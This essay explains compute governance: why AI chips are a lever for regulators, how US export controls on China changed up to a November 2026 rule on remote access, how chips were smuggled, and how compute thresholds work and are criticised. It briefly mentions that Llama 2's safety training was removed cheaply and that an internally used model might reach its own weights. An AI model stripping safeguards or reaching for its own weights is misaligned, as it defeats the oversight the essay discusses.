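# Compute governance: why computing power is a lever for governing AI

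## What makes computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or people?

Compute governance is the use of computing power, above all specialised AI chips and the data centres that hold them, to oversee, steer or restrict the development of AI. Specialists call computing power "compute" and measure it either in chips or in the calculations that chips perform. The case for this approach is that compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and skilled people have rights that limit what a state may do with them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that few companies make and that need buildings and a great deal of electricity to run. A chip that is busy with one user's job also cannot do another's.

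Engineers measure the size of a computing job in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The largest jobs are training runs, which produce a model by adjusting its parameters, also called weights, on data. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor built for training or inference, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. For a big training run, a developer links thousands of AI chips by fast networking into a cluster that works on one job. The biggest runs generally produce frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

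### The idea before 2024

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, was among the first to identify computing power as a policy lever. Hwang observed that hardware and its production are more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor and harder to move out of a government's reach. Hwang also warned that this might not last, because new methods could reduce the need for compute, and dependence on scarce hardware would itself push researchers to look for them. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua applied the idea to competition law in *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), published by Verfassungsblog. They argued that an authority can hardly measure a company's talent, that staff may quit if it orders their transfer to a rival, and that the value of data depends on its quality, age and permitted uses. Compute, by contrast, sits in bulky equipment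 that an authority can count and, if need be, order a company to share or sell. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, then worked out the first detailed monitoring scheme. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep training records that account for the snapshots, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

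### Why compute matters most at the frontier

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the argument. Its nineteen authors came from universities, non-profits and industry, including several from OpenAI. Readers may suspect a bias towards the interests of AI developers, and Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors call that suspicion "healthy" in their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

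The argument starts from the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Over the same period, the number of calculations a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of the growth therefore came from developers buying more chips and running them together.

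Scaling laws gave AI developers a reason to spend more on compute. Researchers have found that each tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's error on its training task by roughly the same fraction. The laws predict that error well, but they predict particular skills badly because a skill can appear suddenly. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, the most compute-intensive branch of AI, biases their analysis towards compute. Their counterexample is AlphaFold 2, which reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The link between compute and capability therefore holds for general-purpose frontier models, but not for every model that could do harm.

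Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a useful lever because, besides being important, it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

### Detecting a large training run

Large-scale training leaves physical traces, and a worked example shows how big they are. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a US executive order of 2023 first set a reporting duty. An H100 performs at most 990 teraFLOP/s, or 990 × 10^12 operations a second. Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that the developer gets 40% of that peak and runs the cluster for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. The number of chips needed is:

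10^26 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kW, so about 4,060 servers draw some 41 MW, not counting cooling, storage and the network between them. That assumes the chips run at 40% of peak. At 30%, the figure Sastry and colleagues use in a cost estimate, the run takes about 43,000 chips and 55 MW. A developer willing to wait six months instead of three needs half the chips and half the power, but the run is no cheaper. At 40% of peak, it takes 70 million chip-hours, which come to roughly $390 million at the same estimate's cloud price of about $5.60 per chip-hour.

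A cluster of this kind is hard to hide because it needs an industrial building, a large power connection, cooling plant and permits, all of which leave records that a government can search. Governments can also use satellite images to find it.

A run of that size would not stand out among other data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 MW in 2023. Any of them could have powered two such runs, and most large data centres hold ordinary cloud hardware rather than AI clusters. The world's stock of AI chips has also grown. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts cumulative AI compute at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. That hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).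 The run in the example would use about 0.2% of the stock. A training run of fixed size gets harder to find every year because there are more places to run it.

Finding the building also does not reveal what the chips are doing. The operator can see more than a satellite image shows, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges internet traffic with them, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. But even an inspector who confirms a training run learns little about the model from that. Shavit points out that training for a social benefit and training for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

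Sastry and colleagues concede most of this, and add that a determined actor might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody has yet shown that this is possible for an AI supercomputer. Heim and colleagues go further in their summary, writing that tens of thousands of advanced chips "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". The 41 MW example supports only the narrower claim that a government with access to sales records, power contracts and cloud accounts can list the places where a run of this size could happen. The government needs the operator's cooperation or an inspection to learn whether one did happen.

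### Keeping people away from chips, and counting them

Computing power is excludable, meaning that people can be denied the use of it. Anyone who wants to run a computation must own AI chips or rent time on them, and whoever holds the chips can refuse access, cut the network connection or switch off the power. A hacker may steal computing time but loses it once the operator notices. Access to published information can't be cut off in this way. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

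The property applies to chips but not to trained models. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only a small amount of hardware to run it, so controlling a large cluster does not let a government restrict copies that have already left it.

Computing power is quantifiable in two ways. Officials can count chips and look up their operations per second, memory, and the speed at which they exchange data. They can also add up the operations in a training run and base a rule on the total. The nearest equivalents for human talent are measures like citation counts, which vary by field and favour older researchers. The paper acknowledges that measures of training compute are not yet fully standardised. One complication is that developers increasingly train with lower-precision numbers, which speeds up each operation, so two training runs with the same total may not involve the same amount of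 work.

Counting chips accurately requires access to company records. Manufacturers do not disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods, and Epoch AI describes its own figures as estimates, "often with significant uncertainty". Outsiders can therefore only roughly estimate the world's compute. A government that wanted a precise figure would have to require companies to report.

### Who makes the chips, and who owns them

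Sastry and colleagues treat the concentrated supply chain as strengthening compute's other properties. With few suppliers, there are fewer places to watch, and a few companies can shut a buyer out by refusing to sell. The chain starts with ASML in the Netherlands, the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes, and Samsung had the rest. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. The leading suppliers are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Together they held 93% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory, according to 2022 figures collected by Belfield and Hua. Newcomers face high costs and long delays.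 An advanced factory cost around $10 billion and took several years to build even then, and ASML's machines took decades to develop.

The largest buyers of AI chips are a few American cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Such companies own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia's top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's summary of Nvidia's disclosures.

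Chip design is in the middle of the supply chain, and the 2024 account of it needs revising. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor that includes the H100, at more than 90%. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which converts chips' peak speed into H100 equivalents, puts Nvidia at 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for five suppliers. Google follows with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000.

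The fall looks steep because the two percentages have different denominators. The older figure counted only GPUs, which left out Google's chips, called TPUs. Compared only with AMD, its main rival in GPUs, Nvidia still had a share of about 93% in late 2025. Chips other than GPUs now make up more of the total. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs.

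Google's rise makes little difference to a government that wants to restrict supply. Google designs its TPUs but TSMC fabricates them, so the choke points at ASML and TSMC remain, and the four American designers together shipped about 97% of the total. Google's rise matters more to a government that wants to count chips, because Google doesn't sell the chips it installs in its own data centres, and a registry built on sales records would miss them.

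China is the exception. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company held about 95% of the Chinese market before US export controls, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Huang has campaigned against the controls and has an interest in a high starting figure, but Nvidia's share has clearly fallen. The market researcher IDC found Nvidia down to 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei up to 28%, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) on the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网). Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together held another 19% of the market.

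These figures are chip counts and don't reflect each chip's speed. Chinese suppliers have passed half of their home market, but Nvidia still leads in frontier training there, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Huawei's 132,000 H100 equivalents in late 2025 were about 3% of the five suppliers' worldwide total.

A small share can still be enough, though. The 10^26 FLOP run above needs some 32,000 H100s, and on paper Huawei shipped four times that capacity in one quarter. Slower networking and less mature software would reduce that margin, and no single customer gets the whole output. Even so, the concentration that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024 now supports a weaker conclusion about China than about other countries. The countries at the choke points can limit how much compute Chinese developers have, but they can no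 longer count on preventing a run of that size.

### Compute beside the other inputs

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on all four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
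| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, and several are debatable. Chinese production and undisclosed sales, for instance, both weaken the case for rating compute "high" throughout. The ranking is more reliable than the individual ratings because no other column comes close to compute's. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, so the supply of trained models is concentrated, but a trained model is a file, and files are hard to find once they have been copied.

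### What governments could do with the lever

Sastry and colleagues derive three capacities from these properties: visibility, allocation and enforcement. They illustrate each with several mechanisms, but stress that they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

Visibility means knowing who develops and uses advanced AI. One proposal for improving it is an international chip registry. Each AI chip would get a unique identifier during production, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger that auditors could check against the chips. The idea is plausible because advanced chip factories are so hard to build that hardly anyone could produce unregistered "ghost chips" of comparable quality. It is still unclear how to attach an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip, and the registry would record where a chip is but not what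 it computes.

Allocation means changing who gets compute, and how fast. The most ambitious example is a "compute reserve", similar to a strategic oil reserve. A government or group of governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them in stages. It might review the situation every six months, for example. If it decided that AI was moving too quickly for society to adapt, it could fill half of the outstanding orders and hold back the rest for at least another six months. Chips lose value in storage, so the reserve would have to rent them out for harmless work while it held them. It would also give its managers control over the pace of AI development, which the paper calls a "sweeping" power that societies rarely grant.

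Enforcement is the capacity to prevent or punish violations. Because most developers rent their chips, cloud companies could set conditions on large-scale access. A developer planning a big deployment would first submit the results of an audit of its model, and would lose access if the cloud company later found a violation. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to set the conditions, because cloud companies make money by granting access. The paper also discusses controls inside the chips, which are far more speculative.

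### Why regulate training as well as use

Sastry and colleagues expect any sensible regime to include rules on how AI is deployed, but they give two reasons why such rules would not be enough against the most severe risks. Their reasons answer the obvious objection that AI should be governed like most industries, through rules on products and their use, rather than through computing power.

Regulators cannot find every deployment of an AI model, because a single copy runs on modest hardware, and copies spread when a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Criminals and foreign intelligence services that steal a model are also the least likely to obey rules about using it. The harm may also bear no relation to the size of the deployment. If one user gets the design of a new pathogen out of a model, the design can spread anywhere. A model that its developer uses only internally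 could still do damage, and might have easier access to private code and to its own weights. Before and during training, by contrast, there are few relevant parties, and they use a lot of hardware.

The reasoning is persuasive for the narrow class of risks it addresses, and compute is the natural input to monitor for that purpose. But a rule at the training stage will sometimes delay a harmless model, because it applies before anyone knows what the model can do. It also doesn't catch everything that happens later. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, with one GPU and $200, and no plausible monitoring of compute would detect a job that small.

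Governments can also use compute to monitor some deployment. Serving millions of users takes large data centres, and Amazon estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload, so a government that can see large clusters can also see large services, but not small ones. An undetected training run matters more than an undetected deployment because, as Shavit notes, once the weights exist, people can copy them without detection and run them on consumer hardware.

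## How have governments used this lever, and has it worked?

Governments have used this lever mainly to deny compute to a rival. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. Some governments also attach legal duties to training runs above a set size, and several provide computing time to researchers who can't afford it. The export controls have gone furthest, and they have been in place long enough to show how well a state can keep compute from a rival in practice.

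### The chip rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence only if it had both high processing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers. These computed about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so Nvidia could sell them without a licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

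BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It kept the licence requirement for the whole of China, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) noted, but replaced the link-speed test with one based on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main licence threshold was a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,840 with 16-bit numbers. BIS also extended the requirement to more countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and to Chinese companies' operations anywhere in the world.

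In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration expanded its chip export controls from a list of restricted countries to a worldwide licensing system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first tier contained the United States and 18 close allies, and the third contained 23 arms-embargoed countries plus Macau. All other countries were in the second tier, which capped how many chips they could buy. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of some advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, the Trump administration announced that it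 would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The next change loosened the controls on China. Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licences to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. The written conditions are strict. A seller may ship China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to US customers, and these shipments may not delay US orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the application must list any remote users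 from China and seven other places. BIS expected to receive about 100 more applications a year.

Exporters had needed a licence since 2023 to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that duty into its own worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce, so exporters were unsure whether the duty still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. Legitimate data centres could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

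### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips it could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, and the customer in China received only the results.

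The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that exemption. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to certain companies. These companies are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent that is. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people.

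"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, added up across the chips in one data centre or in several that operate as a linked whole. BIS's unit hides how low that is. Divided by the H100's TPP, it comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

Those chips and their servers would draw about 1 MW. They amount to a little over a third of DeepSeek's V3 cluster and would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26 FLOP run that takes 32,000 H100s three months. The rule therefore covers clusters well below frontier scale. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be a main subject of companies' comments.

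BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, companies with US headquarters are exempt if exporters file monthly reports. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

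The resulting rules are oddly inconsistent. Under the January policy, if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in China, BIS reviews the application individually, but if it wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS presumes refusal. If it wants to rent more than about 750 of them in someone else's Malaysian data centre, BIS reviews the owner's application individually. Malaysia has a lot at stake in how BIS conducts those reviews. It attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand may now be at risk.

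### What cloud providers can do

Renting lets a customer use a chip without possessing it. Customs officers can inspect a server at a port, but they have nothing to inspect when a customer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Johor. Only the provider knows who the customer is and how many chips they are using.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, describes four roles for cloud providers. As a securer, a provider protects its infrastructure and its customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it records how much compute each customer rents and can give governments that information. As a verifier, it checks that customers' activities match what they have declared. As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules.

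The November rule relies mostly on record keeping and enforcement. Data centres, foundries and exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and data centres must stop serving Chinese companies above the threshold if they have no licence. An operator that relies on the exemption for recommender systems also has to verify whether its customer is ranking videos or training a language model, which is harder than measuring how much compute the customer uses.

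A broader know-your-customer (KYC) scheme has stalled. KYC schemes require cloud providers to establish who is renting their compute, and sometimes to report it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duty. Customer checks have since come in through export licences instead. BIS's November duty applies to overseas data centres, not to foreign customers who rent chips inside the United States.

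### Chips that reached China anyway

Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with 90% confidence. The lower figure is close to what indictments and investigative journalism document. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all AI compute in China.

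Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis give a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (2026). Their firm's data show that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If all of them were H100s in standard servers, that would be about 1.2 million chips, towards the upper end of Epoch AI's range. The two estimates measure different things and may cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. Customs records provide separate evidence about one route, through Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but the records do not prove it.

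Smuggled chips matter far more to China, which has few others, than to Nvidia. They amount to 660,000 H100 equivalents, about 4% of the world's stock, so Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" is defensible from the seller's side (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). China also rents chips that it uses remotely. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

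Enforcement can be slow, as it was with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. US officials began investigating it in 2024 because they suspected it was also routing chips into China. They asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, as ChinaTechNews recounts in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List until November 2026. The listing means that suppliers need a licence to send them any controlled item and should expect a refusal.

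The US Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba, which owns one of the seven companies, says that its unit never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). Malaysia is advising its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). In a separate case, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme (BISI, *AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

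This record weakens the claim by Heim and colleagues that nobody can acquire tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. Buyers in China acquired many times that number, and journalists, analysts and prosecutors mostly noticed only after the chips had arrived. Checks on a chip's location could shorten that delay, if they prove workable.

### Whether the controls make AI safer

BIS justified the November rule by the risk that hostile states could use advanced AI to, for example, develop weapons of mass destruction or run cyber-espionage. It justified the January policy by the need to preserve American technological superiority. It did not design the controls to prevent accidents or to keep AI systems under human control. Misuse by a hostile state is also a safety problem, so the bureau's aims overlap with those of AI safety. People outside the bureau claim that chip controls also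 reduce the other dangers of AI, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a prominent supporter of export controls on chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. An earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), argued that a coalition of democracies with a clear lead could offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting its terms. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei also has a commercial reason to favour the controls.

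Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would benefit from looser US chip export controls, called the controls a failure in 2025 and argued that they had pushed China to build its own chips faster. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo raised a different objection in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), arguing that treating AI as a contest between the two countries makes both less safe and hinders cooperation on shared dangers.

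BISI cites an estimate that, without chip exports to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing capacity as China. The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and the best ones are still some months behind. Chinese developers have kept the lag short partly by finding efficient methods and learning from published American work. Without those advantages, a seven-month lag would correspond to little more than a twofold difference in compute, since training compute doubles about every six months. Smuggled and rented chips have also narrowed the gap. If the United States had blocked both routes from the start, and Grunewald's estimate is right, China would have roughly half the compute it has now, a difference of about six months at the historical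 pace.

The controls may have given American developers some extra months, but the export rules don't require developers to use that time for testing or restraint. A company can use its lead to build the next model sooner instead. For the controls to do much for safety, supporters also need a policy that binds the leading developers.

There is even less support for the bargaining argument. In January 2026 the United States gave up part of its leverage by opening a path for H200 sales to China. Its conditions cover American supply, chip testing and customer screening, but not how Chinese developers test or restrain their models.

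Huang's prediction looks half right. Demand that Nvidia cannot legally meet has helped Chinese suppliers take more than half of their home market, although China was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of that growth. SemiAnalysis calculated that the foundry SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But these dies need high-bandwidth memory to become finished AI chips, and the controls keep that memory scarce. Mainly because of this shortage, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. So far, the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking more than they have encouraged it, but that may change if Chinese companies solve the memory problem.

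The effect on the race is harder to measure. In 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, which many observers read as retaliation. Yet in November 2024, two years into the controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chip controls evidently do not rule out every agreement, but it is unknown whether a wider one would have been possible without them.

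### Providing compute instead of withholding it

Governments can also change who has compute by supplying it. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives researchers time on machines contributed by federal agencies and companies. The European Union's EuroHPC programme and the UK's AI Research Resource build their own supercomputers. The biggest EuroHPC machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's speed, and Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's chip programme alone added about forty times JUPITER's capacity and 180 times Isambard-AI's. JUPITER could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about four months if it ran nothing else. Public machines of this size let academics study and test models, but they do not give governments a frontier developer of their own.

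## Does training compute still show which models need oversight?

Training compute still helps regulators identify the models where new capabilities are likely to appear first. It is a much weaker guide to which models are dangerous, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability and can add more after the main training run. Laws that rely on training compute therefore work best when crossing a threshold triggers an examination of the model without determining its outcome.

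### What the law attaches to a training run

A training compute threshold is an amount of training compute, in FLOP, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

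Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act in June 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that they mostly gave Brussels more time. The 10^25 threshold was still in force in September (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

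In the United States, Executive Order 14110, in force from 2023 until January 2025, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26. Every developer above it must publish basic information about its model and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The same month the governor signed it, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. His order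 does not repeal either state law, because only Congress or a court can override them.

The number of models above these thresholds is uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above 10^25, a few more that analysts estimated were above it, and none above 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and that 81 will have passed 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 initially singled out frontier models but is coming to include any large model.

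### Hooker's case against thresholds

The fullest critique is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), in which she called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, which builds multilingual models. She thinks a single threshold would penalise such models because each added language takes more compute.

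Hooker argues first that the link between compute and performance is unstable. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, lost to Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. But parameters are not compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model trains on. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used 15 trillion:

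Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model had about 1/22 as many parameters but used about a fifth as much training compute, which is still a large gain in efficiency for models released seven months apart. However, both models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether compute identifies the most capable models.

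Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. Regulators need to know when a dangerous skill will appear, and scaling laws predict this badly. Code-writing has improved fairly predictably with compute, but many other skills have not, and researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. No government had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler also concede that nobody knows at what level of compute the risk starts.

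The measure itself also has gaps. Hooker asks how to count compute for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each input (a "mixture of experts") or for a product that chains several models together. A developer could have avoided the American biology threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Two models with equal training FLOP count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. Regulators can fix some of these gaps by writing better definitions. The EU and California count later training as well as the first run, and in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on estimating the total.

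Instead of a fixed threshold, Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with tests for the risks a government has said it cares about. This would give regulators a predictable workload. But developers could not know before training whether their models would rank high enough to be examined, and the index would include tests that can only be run on a trained model.

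### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker expects too much from a threshold. Training compute correlates with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk. These correlations are loose, so Heim and Koessler also call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". In their view, regulators should use a threshold only to learn that a model exists and to make its developer test it for dangers. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on the results. EU law already takes this approach to online platforms, which must assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

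Training compute is useful for identifying which models need oversight because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the code or data. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Treating a compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since those models only undergo an unnecessary evaluation. It is a weaker answer to the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, which get no further scrutiny unless someone notices them by other means. The filter's value therefore depends on how quickly the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls.

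### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

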